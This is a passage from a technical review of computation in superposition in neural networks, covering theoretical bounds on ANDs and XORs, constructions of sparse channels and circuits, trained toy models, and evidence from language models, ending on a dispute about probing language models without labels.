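The theorem is about a family of tasks, and any single task in the family may have a very short description, so it is harder to apply to a trained language model, which computes one function. Adler and Shavit reply that the bound applies to the architecture before training. They also sketch an extension in which the weights would need about r log r bits if training the same architecture on differently shuffled copies of a text of r words always gave clearly different functions. They do not prove that the functions would differ, and it looks doubtful. Shuffling destroys nearly everything in a text except the word frequencies, so two shuffled copies may well produce nearly the same model unless the model memorises them.

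### Universal AND leaves the choice to the probe

A square matrix of 8-bit weights connecting 10,000 neurons to 10,000 others can specify about 34 million chosen ANDs, far fewer than the 500 billion that Universal AND computes. Part of the gap arises because Universal AND gives each of the million features its own input, so its layer has 10 billion weights instead of 100 million. But even that many 8-bit weights could specify fewer than three billion chosen ANDs.

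The amount of information the weights must store explains the rest of the gap. If the outputs may come in any order, the weights only have to record which pairs to compute. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs. Specifying 1,000 of them takes about 10 bits per AND, and specifying half of them takes about 2 bits per AND. Specifying all of them takes no bits, because there is only one way to choose every pair. Universal AND computes every pair, so it is a single fixed function, which is why random weights are good enough for it.

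Somebody reading the layer still has to choose one pair among 500 billion, and specifying that pair takes about 39 bits. The probe's weights store those bits but don't count towards the layer's size, and a researcher can fit as many probes as time allows.

The network itself can read features only with the weights it has stored. If the next layer also has 10,000 neurons, its 100 million incoming weights hold 800 million bits at 8 bits each, which is enough to pick out about 20 million ANDs. The limit of roughly d²/log d therefore applies again in the next layer, to the ANDs that the network selects and uses. The other 499.98 billion can still be read with the right probe.

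### Computational channels

Adler and Shavit's construction computes any chosen list of m′ ANDs in a constant number of layers, using about √m′·log m′ neurons. This is within a factor of √(log m′) of their lower bound. Inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition, and a threshold removes the accumulated noise, so the network can repeat the computation layer after layer.

Each feature gets a random set of neurons, on the order of log m in size, and each neuron's activation is the number of active features assigned to it. Averaging over a feature's set gives 1 plus a little noise if the feature is on, and only the noise if it is off. To compute a AND b, the output gets its own random set of neurons, called its channel, and a and b both connect to every neuron in it. With a bias of −1, these neurons output 1 if both features are on and 0 if only one is. The next step averages over the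 channel, writes the result into a new code and applies a threshold. Reading out the features one by one would need a matrix with a row for each feature, but the designer multiplies the large matrices together in advance, so the running network only uses d by d matrices.

The sets are small because of the noise. Suppose a network with a million neurons represents 33 million features, three of which are active, using 50 neurons per feature, and only has to copy the features into a new code. Each neuron in the new code adds up the readings of about 1,670 features, which together use about 83,000 neurons. Only 150 of the million neurons are active, so about 12 of those 83,000 are active by chance, and each adds 1/50 to the total. The noise averages 0.25 and reaches the threshold of 1/2 in about one in 800 neurons.

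With ten million features and three of them on, the error-correction layer of Hänni and colleagues already gets one neuron in ninety wrong at the same width. It gives each feature about 580 neurons, so more than a quarter of feature pairs share at least one neuron. With sets of 50 neurons, only about one pair in 400 shares any, and the other pairs don't interfere.

Channels stop working when one feature appears in many ANDs, because turning on that feature adds 1 to the input of every neuron in the channel of each AND it belongs to. In a layer of 10,000 neurons with 20 neurons per channel, a feature in 10 ANDs feeds 200 channel positions, and about two neurons fire wrongly because they happen to be in two of its channels. A feature in 1,000 ANDs feeds 20,000 positions, an average of two per neuron, so most of the layer fires even though no AND is true.

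Adler and Shavit call the number of outputs that depend on an input its feature influence, and they treat an input as heavy if its influence exceeds the fourth root of m′. For a million ANDs, that threshold is about 32. Each AND takes two inputs, so the million ANDs have two million input slots, and at most about 63,000 features can be heavy. That is few enough for the network to give each heavy feature a reusable random set of neurons, as the Universal AND construction does. ANDs that combine a heavy and a light input need a third method, which includes a separate detector for when two heavy features are both on.

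The width needed for the guarantee grows by a factor of about s·2ˢ·log m when s features are active. With ten active features, s·2ˢ alone is over 10,000, so the construction comes close to the lower bound only when very few features are active.

### Storing features takes much less room than computing them

A layer can store far more features than it can compute. If the number of active features and the tolerated error stay fixed, a layer can store m features in a width proportional to log m. Doubling the width therefore squares the number of features the layer can store, but multiplies the number it can compute by a little less than four. The smaller limit applies whenever the network has to compute the features itself rather than being given them.

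How much width storage takes also depends on how the features are read. Garg and colleagues prove that when up to s features are on, a width of order s² log m is enough for a weighted sum to read every feature to within a fixed error. They also prove that it cannot be much smaller, since any such code needs at least about s² log(m/s)/log s dimensions. With an arbitrary method of decoding, classical results from compressed sensing give a width of order s log(m/s). For a million features, and leaving out the constants, the two formulas give:

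| Features on (s) | Linear reading, s² log m | Nonlinear decoding, s log(m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 124 | 38 |
| 10 | 1,380 | 115 |
| 100 | 138,000 | 920 |

The square comes from interference that adds up across the s active features. If the reading has to be right for every combination of features, it has to be right even when the errors all have the same sign. Each error must then be below ε/s, and keeping the overlaps between all m directions that small takes about (s/ε)² log m dimensions.

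A nonlinear decoder can avoid this because it reads the features together. The standard method, basis pursuit, picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activation vector. This only requires that different sparse lists give different vectors. The width s log(m/s) is roughly the number of bits needed to specify which s of the m features are on.

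A feature's probe need not point along that feature's direction, so Garg and colleagues could not prove their lower bound just by showing that some feature directions overlap. They use the m × m matrix of each probe's response to each feature's direction. Its diagonal entries are near 1, and its rank is at most d because the features are represented in d dimensions. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a matrix like this with low enough rank must have a large off-diagonal entry. Applying the theorem to subsets of the features shows that every subset of about m/(4s) features contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem on graphs then implies that some feature has at least 2s others interfering with it. At least s of those errors have the same sign, and turning on those s features pushes the reading past the tolerated error.

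Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for probes that only have to classify binary features correctly with a threshold, and they show that adding a bias and an increasing activation function such as ReLU to the reading makes no real difference. Shi and colleagues give an example in which ReLU recovers feature values better than a linear reading does. Two sparse features share a single number x, with the first adding 1 to x and the second subtracting 1. ReLU(x) reads the first and ReLU(−x) the second, correctly as long as they are never on together, while any linear reading leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. This does not contradict the bound, because a threshold on x at 1/2 already separates the first feature's on cases from its off cases, so the ReLU improves the value read out without making any new feature separable.

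The factor of s² applies to the worst case. With a million random directions in a thousand dimensions, ten typical active features disturb the reading of another feature by about 0.1. The ten features that overlap most with it would disturb it by about 1.4, which is more than the signal, but such a combination is extremely rare. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) analyzes both cases for a linear reading followed by a bias and a ReLU. If the reading must be correct for every combination, at most about √(d/log m) features can be active. If the active features are random and the directions are well spread, the reading succeeds with high probability for up to about d/log m active features. For typical inputs, then, linear reading needs a width of order s log m, nearly the same as nonlinear decoding.

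### The XORs of sparse features are not sparse

All of this depends on how many features are on at once, and that number is very different for ANDs and XORs. If s of m input features are on, the AND of a pair is on only when both features are on, so s(s − 1)/2 ANDs are on. The XOR of a pair is on when exactly one of the two is on, so s(m − s) XORs are on. With three of 1,000 input features on, 3 ANDs and 2,991 XORs are on.

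If a layer stored every AND in its own random direction in 10,000 dimensions, the interference would be about √(3/10,000), or 0.017. For XORs it would be √(2,991/10,000), or 0.55, which is too much to tell 0 from 1 reliably.

The probe in the previous section could still read XORs because it combined readings of a, b and their AND, rather than looking for an XOR direction. If a layer did give each XOR its own direction, three active features would turn on 2,991 XORs, but the activation vector could be written with only six terms. For each feature a, let V_a be the sum of the directions of all 999 XORs that involve a. Adding V_a for the three active features counts each XOR that is on once, and counts the three XORs between two active features, which are off, twice. The activation vector therefore equals the sum of three V's minus twice the directions of those three pairs. If the XOR directions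 have length 1, each V has a length of about 32, so the vector consists of three strong basic features and three weak ANDs. A sparse autoencoder is trained to describe activations with few active directions, so it would tend to find the six-term description.

The count also prevents a second layer from computing all XORs of XORs by the same construction. If the 499,500 XORs were the inputs to another Universal AND layer, 2,991 of them would be active. To keep the pairwise signal from vanishing, the connection probability would have to fall to about one in 3,000. At that probability, the layer would need about 900 million neurons for two inputs to share 100 of them.

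### A ceiling on XORs of many features

A separate argument rules out all the higher XORs together, however the network might produce them. Take n features that vary freely, so that all 2ⁿ combinations occur. The XOR of a group of features is on when an odd number of them are on. Counting the empty group, whose XOR is always off, there are 2ⁿ groups. For two features, with + for off and − for on, the full table is:

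| | Neither on | Only a | Only b | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty group | + | + | + | + |
| a | + | − | + | − |
| b | + | + | − | − |
| a XOR b | + | − | − | + |

For any n, any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns, so the rows are all perpendicular to each other if we treat the signs as 1 and −1.

Suppose weighted sums of d activations, plus constants, give all these values exactly. Then every row is a weighted sum of the same d + 1 rows, one for each activation and one for the constant. The table has 2ⁿ perpendicular rows, so d must be at least 2ⁿ − 1. Allowing a small error ε in each value lowers this bound only slightly. The d + 1 rows can account for at most a fraction (d + 1)/2ⁿ of the table, so the mean squared error is at least 1 − (d + 1)/2ⁿ. It is also at most (2ε)², because an error of ε on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 2ε on the table's scale from −1 to 1. Hence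 d + 1 is at least (1 − 4ε²)·2ⁿ. If a network's activations also reflect other properties of the text, the same argument applies to the average activation vector for each combination of features.

Llama-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, enough for the 4,096 groups that twelve features give. Thirteen features give 8,192 groups, so some XOR must have an error of at least 0.31. With twenty features, some XOR must have an error of at least 0.499, which is hardly better than always answering one half.

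It is easier for a feature to be separable than readable. Two dimensions are enough to make a, b and a XOR b all separable. Suppose "only a", "only b" and "both on" are the corners of a triangle and "neither on" is its centre. Each of the three functions is on at two of the corners, and a straight line can separate those two from the centre and the third corner. The earlier proof that no line finds XOR does not apply because the four points do not form a parallelogram. But the best weighted sum for each function is still off by 1/3, so none of the three is readable with any precision.

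In 2001, Jürgen Forster proved a lower bound on the number of dimensions needed for weighted sums to match every sign in a table. Applied to the XOR table, it shows that separating all the XORs of n features takes at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions, so 5,120 dimensions allow at most 24 features. The true maximum may be lower. One construction uses three numbers for each pair of features, as in the triangle (two coordinates and a constant), and multiplies them together across pairs. It separates all the XORs with about 3^(n/2) numbers, which fits 15 features into 5,120 dimensions. However, its margins are only about one part in two thousand, so the interference in a real network would swamp them.

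The ceiling matters for any claim that the XOR of two linearly represented features is always linearly represented. XORs are themselves features, so the rule would apply to them too. Starting from a, b and c, it would make a XOR b linearly represented, then (a XOR b) XOR c, and eventually the XOR of every group of features. No model of this width can satisfy the rule for 25 or more features that occur in all combinations. At most, the rule can hold for basic features and perhaps for a few levels of XORs built from them.

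When m features vary freely, their pairwise XORs form about m²/2 perpendicular rows of the same kind, so 5,120 dimensions can hold all the pairwise XORs of only about 100 features if each value must be accurate to within 0.1.

### Inputs that are not sparse

Without sparsity, superposition saves almost no neurons if the computed values must be readable. If a layer computes m′ ANDs of separate pairs of freely varying features, the ANDs are statistically independent, and by the rank argument, reading all of them to within 0.1 takes at least 0.95m′ neurons. It is harder to determine whether fewer neurons would be enough under a looser standard, such as one that allows a further threshold to clean up each reading, and this question leads to a well-known conjecture in computer science.

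The Orthogonal Vectors problem is to decide, given two lists of N binary vectors, whether some vector in the first list is orthogonal to some vector in the second. Two binary vectors are orthogonal if no position has a 1 in both, so the AND of the two entries at every position is 0. Checking every pair of vectors takes about N² steps. The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture is that no algorithm can solve the problem in N^(2−δ) steps for any fixed δ > 0, even when the vectors are only a constant times log N long.

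A layer that computed many ANDs of arbitrary inputs with few neurons would be a small circuit for testing whether two vectors are orthogonal. Ryan Williams shows in *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture and Non-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds* (2024) that if no faster algorithm exists for this problem, as the conjecture states, certain kinds of small circuit cannot exist. According to Adler and Shavit, who credit Williams, a single layer that computed m′ ANDs without any sparsity assumption would refute the conjecture if its width were much smaller than m′/log m′.

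Until October 2026, there was a strong reason to believe the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, because the strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis says that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, grows exponentially with the number n of variables. The strong version says that as the formula's clauses get longer, no method stays much faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. In October 2026, AI systems refuted both hypotheses. OpenAI published one proof, and Anthropic published another, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which one of its internal Claude models found.

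The strong hypothesis implies the conjecture but not the reverse, so refuting the two hypotheses did not refute the conjecture. Lance Fortnow makes this point about all the consequences of the hypotheses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. In *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (November 2026), Chukhin wrote that the conjecture was still open and that the new algorithms are not known to give a faster one for orthogonal vectors. The best known method beats N² only slightly, and its advantage shrinks as the vectors get longer. A non-sparse layer of the kind Adler and Shavit describe would therefore still be a major discovery, but the strong hypothesis has already been refuted, so there is less reason than before to think such a layer impossible.

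Chukhin also proves, without relying on any conjecture, that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need nearly N² gates for the problem when the vectors are somewhat longer, with length a fixed power of log N. This does not settle the question for neural networks, because a ReLU neuron can add up many inputs, which these circuits cannot do with few gates.

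## Do trained networks learn to compute in superposition?

So far, the weights of every layer have been designed by hand or drawn at random. Training instead starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures the network's errors. Whether this leads to shared neurons depends heavily on the choice of loss. With squared error, the usual choice, a well-known case of 50 neurons computing 100 functions proved to be an artefact. A loss that penalizes large errors more heavily produced a real case.

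### A dense circuit for every pair

For *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained one ReLU layer on Universal AND, with 1,000 neurons and 100 features, exactly three on at a time. Each feature had its own input, so the only shortage was of neurons, with 1,000 for 4,950 pairs. A second set of trained weights read out the ANDs. An AND is false on most inputs, so a network that always outputs zero would score well. To prevent this, Newgas weighted the loss so that the three cases, with neither, one or both features of a pair on, counted equally.

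The trained weights took only two values, about 0.1 and −0.25. A typical neuron had a weight of 0.1 on about three quarters of the features and −0.25 on the rest, in no visible pattern. Every neuron responded to every feature and contributed to every output, whereas a neuron in the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues does not respond to most features.

To see how a AND b can be read from such a layer, sort the neurons into four classes by their weights on a and b:

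- Class A has 0.1 on both (about 562 of the 1,000 neurons).
- Class B1 has 0.1 on a and −0.25 on b (about 188).
- Class B2 has −0.25 on a and 0.1 on b (about 188).
- Class C has −0.25 on both (about 62).

With a bias of 0.05 and no other features on, the neurons in each class give these outputs:

| Output of | Neither on | Only a on | Only b on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a class A neuron | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
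| a class B1 neuron | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| a class B2 neuron | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| a class C neuron | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the read-out, 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For example, when both features are on, a B1 neuron receives 0.1 − 0.25 + 0.05 = −0.1, so its ReLU outputs zero. The last row exactly equals the AND of the two features. It adds the outputs of the classes whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts those of the classes whose weights have opposite signs, which is essentially how one reads the AND from a random layer. Other combinations of the four classes give other logical functions, including XOR.

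Other active features shift each neuron's input up or down at random. If b is off, these shifts affect classes A and B1 equally on average, and likewise B2 and C, so the reading still averages zero. With three features on, the weights above give an average reading of 1.05 for a true AND. The scatter is about 0.03 with both features of the pair on, 0.06 with one and 0.12 with neither. In a sparse layer of the same size with connection probability 0.1, each pair would share only about ten neurons. With one feature of the pair on, the reading would average 0.2 instead of zero, with a scatter of about 0.13.

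Newgas estimates the variance of the error at about s²/d for the dense circuit and s/(√d · log²m) for the sparse one. A dense reading averages over all d neurons, which divides the variance by d. Each active feature adds noise to every neuron, which gives one factor of s. The other factor comes from the read-out weights, which have to grow by a factor of about √s because the classes become harder to tell apart as more features become active. In the sparse circuit, each neuron is less noisy, but a reading averages over only the few neurons that the pair of features shares.

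By these formulas, the dense circuit is better when s is below about √d/log²m, but they hold only for very wide layers. For m = 100 features and d = 1,000 neurons, the limit would be s = 1.5 active features, and the "sparse" design would connect each neuron to two thirds of the features. The direct calculation for three active features is more informative at this size.

The circuit breaks down when more features are on. With the weights above, the average reading for a true AND falls from 1.05 with three features on to 0.44 with ten and 0.16 with fifty, while the noise per neuron grows. In the experiments, training began to settle on worse solutions with about ten features on, particularly when there were no more neurons than features. Some networks output 0.4(a + b) for every pair, which is not an AND. In others, the first layer stayed near its random starting weights and the network relied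 on the read-out.

These networks do compute more ANDs than they have neurons, but the first layer didn't need to learn much for this to happen. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the read-out, a similar pattern of read-out weights appeared, and the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. The read-out also had 10 million weights of its own, so training never had to select which ANDs the layer would compute.

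The network spread every AND over all its neurons even when it had enough to give each pair its own, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the density either. Newgas suggests the cause is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, which favours many small contributions over a few large ones.

### Fifty neurons and a hundred ReLUs

In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues published a small network as a test case for interpretability methods. It had 50 ReLU neurons and was trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, few of which were non-zero at a time. They called this compressed computation. Ignoring one input gives an average squared error of 1/6, because the input is positive half the time and the square of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 averages 1/3. A network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest therefore has an average loss of half that,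 or 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike, so it seemed to compute in superposition.

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026, first posted in June 2025), Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues traced the gain to a side effect of the design. The network represented its inputs as random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons straight to the output. Two such directions overlap by about 0.03, so each input arrived with a little of all the others mixed in. The neurons had to correct for this, so their target was in effect ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix of small numbers that mixes the inputs.

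This extra task made the problem easier. For positive inputs, the target is x + Mx. Adding Mx stretches some combinations of the inputs by a factor of up to about 1.5 and shrinks others to about 0.3 of their size. Fifty neurons can cover the 50 largest combinations, which leaves out less than half of the target. Bhagat and colleagues found that the trained weights lay mostly along the 50 combinations that M enlarges.

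Braun and colleagues had supposed that the residual connection only helped training along. Three tests count against this:

- With M removed from the target, training on sparse inputs never beat 0.083.
- The loss fell steadily as the entries of M grew, up to a typical size of about 0.03, and rose again for larger ones.
- When a network trained with M continued its training on clean targets, its loss went straight back to 0.083.

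Bhagat and colleagues also computed a set of weights from M alone, without training. These weights also beat 0.083 but did not match the trained network, so part of its mechanism remains unexplained.

### Squared errors and fourth powers

A simplified version of the task shows why squared error does so little to encourage sharing neurons. Without the ReLUs, the network is a linear map through 50 numbers. If each of the 100 inputs is set to 1 in turn, the total squared error over all outputs is at least 50. A network can reach this minimum either by getting 50 inputs right and ignoring the others, or by getting every input half right, with slight interference everywhere. If errors are raised to the fourth power instead of squared, the first solution has a total error of 50 and the second only about 6.

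Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, tried this on the full problem. They removed the residual connection, so the target was just ReLU(x), and made each input non-zero 2 percent of the time. Under squared error the network again learned half the functions and ignored the rest. Under the fourth-power loss it learned all 100 about equally well. To measure how evenly the error was spread, they divided its standard deviation across features by its mean. This ratio was 0.999 under squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for every loss exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8.

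In the trained network, each input had a large positive weight (about 0.34) on five to seven neurons and a slightly negative weight (about −0.02) on the others. Each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. The neurons on which an input had large weights acted as its codeword. When the researchers moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of a second feature's codeword of the same length, the strongest output was always the second feature's. The output weights nearly inverted the input weights.

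Three numbers almost suffice to describe the whole network once the codewords are given: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for the others and an overall scale for the output. The researchers built networks to this recipe and compared their fourth-power losses with that of the trained network:

| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Designed codewords with equal loads and small overlaps, three numbers | 1.12 |
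| The trained network's own codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Random codewords, three numbers | 1.90 |
| Half the functions exact, a constant offset for the rest | about 26 |
| Half the functions exact, the rest ignored | about 28 |
| A random network | about 56 |

A 28-fold gap in fourth powers corresponds to errors about 2.3 times as large, which is still a clear difference. This setup has no mixing matrix that could explain the gap, so the result is the best evidence so far that training can produce computation in superposition. The codewords resemble the random sparse sets of Hänni and colleagues, though the task here is to compute a ReLU of each input instead of an AND of two inputs. Designed codewords do as well as learned ones, so it matters little which neurons belong to which codeword. The researchers also scaled up to 1,000 features and 500 neurons and again found the error evenly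 spread, but they did not check the mechanism at that size.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports the same contrast in 400 small networks. After squared-error training, the mean squared interference under the best linear reading was 19 to 32 times the smallest value possible for that many features and dimensions. After fourth-power training, it was within 0.02 percent of that minimum. A random set of directions comes equally close to the minimum, so fourth-power training preserves an arrangement that is easy to get by chance, while squared-error training destroys it.

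Some networks trained with squared error still share neurons. The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues did so because its final ReLU removed negative interference. Braun's network had no final ReLU, so all of its interference added to the error.

Language models train on cross-entropy rather than either of these losses. Cross-entropy measures how much probability the model gave to the text that came next. In *Neural networks learn Bloom filters* (2026), Alex Gibson used an equivalent loss to train a small ReLU network that received a few tokens (words or pieces of words) from a large vocabulary and had to give exactly those tokens equal probability. It also learned a sparse code, with input weights that fell into two groups.

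The trained network behaved much like a Bloom filter, a data structure that stores a set by marking several positions for each item. The filter accepts an item as a member of the set if all its positions are marked. It never misses a member, but it occasionally accepts a non-member whose positions other items have marked. Gibson's network made the same kind of mistake. On rare inputs, it gave an extra token nearly the same probability as the correct tokens, whose positions covered all of the extra token's. The result makes it more plausible that cross-entropy can also reward shared neurons, although Gibson stresses that it is not evidence about large models.

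### Networks that recognise pairs

Adler and Shavit's construction gives each chosen AND its own channel of neurons, but their proof did not show whether training finds such channels. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output. The output had to be on if both inputs in any of eight given pairs were on.

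The weights looked disorderly until the researchers put the columns of paired inputs side by side and kept only the neurons with a positive output weight. In these neurons, the two columns of each pair were nearly identical. For example, inputs 3 and 11 had positive weights on the same six neurons. Each neuron belonged to several channels, and one responded to four pairs. A wrong pair, such as inputs 3 and 4, shared only two of these neurons and so produced a weaker signal.

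In neurons with a negative weight on the output, paired inputs tended to have weights of opposite sign, so they cancelled when both were on. If only one was on, the neuron could fire and push the output down.

The structure was regular enough that the researchers could recover the hidden formula from the weights alone. They matched each input with the other input whose weights, ignoring signs, were most similar. Given enough training data, this nearly always found all the pairs.

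These channels are still not computation in superposition in the strict sense, because the network had 16 neurons for eight ANDs and could have given each AND its own neuron. The researchers suggest that training found an overlapping solution instead because there are many more of them than separate ones. They also tested ANDs of four inputs, with 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Errors began to appear when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons, which is where superposition would have started to help. The test was hard because in every false example, three of the four inputs of some AND were on.

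The same two kinds of neuron appear in a simpler task, in which a network receives a first name and a last name and must decide whether they belong together, as "Babe" and "Ruth" do. Two researchers built a network by hand that handles eight athletes with six neurons. Each neuron is assigned four athletes and is active when the first name and the last name both come from that group, even if they belong to different athletes. Each athlete has three neurons, and no two athletes have the same three. A correct pair therefore activates three neurons and an incorrect pair at most two, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. This method needs only 12 neurons for 64 athletes.

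They then trained a six-neuron network on the task. A couple of its neurons provided evidence for genuine names, as in the hand-built design, but the rest formed pairs that provided evidence against false ones. In each pair, each first name gets a score and the matching last name gets the opposite score, such as +2 for "Peyton" and −2 for "Manning". One neuron computes ReLU(s) and the other ReLU(−s), where s is the sum of the two scores. Both output zero for a genuine name because the scores cancel, and one of them fires for any other combination.

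Two neurons of this kind can check any number of names, as long as no name belongs to two people. This does not violate Adler and Shavit's information limit, because the weights still record which names belong together. Each name needs its own score, and telling n scores apart takes about log₂ n bits of precision per name.

In a separate test, a two-neuron network with a leaky version of ReLU reliably learned the cancelling scheme when its scores started out negative, but needed extra help otherwise. The scheme gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't identify the athlete. A network needs that information to go on to name the athlete's sport, and the voting neurons keep it.

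### From single gates to whole circuits

Logic gates are a small part of what a network might usefully compute in parallel. In October 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel extended the idea from single ANDs to whole small networks, or circuits. They asked how many circuits a large network can run if only a few are in use on any one input.

Their design copies each neuron of a small circuit onto several neurons of the large network, which other circuits also use. Averaging over the copies recovers the original neuron's output, because the other circuits disturb only a few copies at once. Their calculation of how errors build up over several layers was wrong. Linda Linsefors and Bushnaq corrected it in *Circuits in Superposition 2* (June 2025) and changed the construction so that any two circuits share at most one neuron.

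Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network with d neurons per layer can hold about d²/(z²w²) circuits of width w if at most z are in use at once. For example, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer can hold about 111,000 circuits that are ten neurons wide, with at most three in use. If the circuits shared no neurons, only 1,000 would fit. The formula grows with the number of weights in a layer, d², as Adler and Shavit's limit does.

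Without some way to suppress noise, errors in this example would grow about tenfold from one layer to the next and ruin the scheme. The construction avoids this by keeping the neurons of unused circuits below zero, so that the ReLU blocks their noise and only the neurons of circuits in use let errors through. It also assumes that unused circuits tolerate small disturbances and that the circuits' weights are unrelated to each other.

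The circuits can be arbitrary small networks, so the argument doesn't require them to use one-dimensional features. Bushnaq and Mendel point out that a circuit may occupy a subspace of several dimensions and use representations inside it that are neither sparse nor linear. A network could then compute in superposition without its features being single directions.

Most trained examples of computation in superposition have only one layer of neurons, so their inputs contain no errors from earlier layers. Linsefors tested whether this matters in small networks. With one layer and clean inputs, circuits did not connect sparsely to the neurons, but they did when she added noise to the inputs to imitate a later layer. These results suggest that the dense circuit Newgas found may occur only in networks without noise from earlier layers. Linsefors describes her results as preliminary, and she used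 squared error, which she considers the wrong loss for encouraging superposition.

### Evidence from language models

The main argument that real language models compute in superposition is based on how they recall facts. The language model GPT-2 can complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and it also stores facts about Michael Phelps and many other Michaels. It cannot load all of these facts into its activation vector whenever "Michael" appears, since sparse autoencoders suggest that the vector holds only about 30 to 100 features at a time. It must therefore look up the right fact from the combination of "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport", which is an AND. If it stores more such facts than it has neurons, it must compute more ANDs than it has neurons.

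The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons, and it is easy to believe that it knows more facts than that, although the argument does not count them. The weaker step is the assumption that recalling a fact requires computing an AND. "Michael" might raise the scores of basketball and swimming, and "Jordan" those of basketball and the Middle East. Basketball then has the highest total score, and so the highest probability, without any neuron detecting the combination of names. The argument shows that computation in superposition would be useful to a model that memorises, but not how much of its memory works that way.

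The evidence from individual neurons is mixed. In the worked example with 10,000 neurons, about 3 percent were active on an input, whereas Linsefors and Bushnaq give about 20 percent for GPT-2. They do not count this against superposition, because a pair of active neurons can also cancel noise. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat below 0 and above 1.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that a small share of a model's neurons can account for particular behaviours. Using plain neurons, it reproduces a case study from earlier work that used transcoders, which are wider, sparser replacements that imitate a layer of neurons. This fits badly with a circuit like Newgas's, in which every neuron contributes to everything, but is compatible with codewords of five to seven neurons.

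*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are essentially single neurons. It also looked for neurons in an original layer that a narrower "student" layer imitates without having a matching neuron of its own. About 7 percent of the original neurons met its test for this, and 9 percent had a match. The unmatched neurons could be evidence of superposition, but the test is weak. The student's activity explained 62 percent of their variance, only slightly more than the 53 percent it explained for neurons that failed the test.

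The most direct test looks for error correction, which a deep network needs if it computes in superposition. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activation vectors from an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured how much the second-to-last layer changed. Small rotations had almost no effect, as if later layers were removing the disturbance. A network that corrects interference should still respond to a smaller rotation towards a true feature direction than towards a mixture of two, because a mixture looks more like noise.

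The true feature directions in a language model are unknown, so the researchers used candidates, which they found by averaging the difference in activations between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They did the same for other concepts, for natural languages and for programming languages. They then summarised the response to each pair of directions with an exponent. An exponent of 2 means that a push along a mixture of the two directions has the same effect as a push of the same size along either one, after adjusting for the sensitivity to each direction. A higher exponent means that a mixture needs a larger push to have the same effect.

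The median exponent for these candidates was 2.30 in Google's Gemma-2-9B and above 2 in five other models. Directions built in the same way from unrelated texts had a median exponent of 2.02. When the researchers gradually rotated the candidates towards random directions, the exponent fell to 2.

The effect is consistent but small. With an exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions must be pushed only about 5 percent further than a pure direction. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4, which corresponds to 12 to 15 percent. The exponent dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions were moderately misaligned with the true ones, so the effect in the language models could be stronger than measured if the candidate directions were imperfect.

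Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also suggest that training may make models robust to small disturbances for unrelated reasons, or that later layers may pull unusual activations back towards their normal range. In preliminary searches, some directions with high exponents did not otherwise behave like features. The study also tested only 33 contrastive directions in models with thousands of dimensions, which is too few to show that a model singles out more directions than it has dimensions, as superposition requires.

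## Do language models linearly represent XORs of unrelated features?

A probe can read the AND of any two features from a wide layer with random weights, and it can use the AND to get the XOR. If real language models behave even roughly like such a layer, probes should find XORs of unrelated features in them. Marks (2024) set out to show that they don't, but reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* that they do, at least in Llama-2-13B.

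### A dispute about probing without labels

The question came up in late 2023, in the comments on a Google DeepMind paper about contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding out what a model believes without labelled data. CCS turns each question into two texts, one that answers it "true" and one that answers it "false", so exactly one is correct. It then trains a probe to give the two texts in each pair opposite answers with high confidence. Truth has this property, and the hope is that the probe will learn to detect it.

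A probe could also give opposite answers by detecting which text contains the word "true". To prevent this, CCS subtracts the average activation vector of the "true" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "false" texts. Any weighted sum of the activations then has the same average over both groups.

The DeepMind researchers showed that CCS can still learn an irrelevant feature. In one experiment they added "banana" or "shed" to the texts at random, and the probe learned to track that word. Because its outputs also had to be opposite within each pair, the probe was on for "true" with "banana" and for "false" with "shed", and off for the other two combinations. This is the XOR of "contains true" and "contains banana", with on and off swapped.

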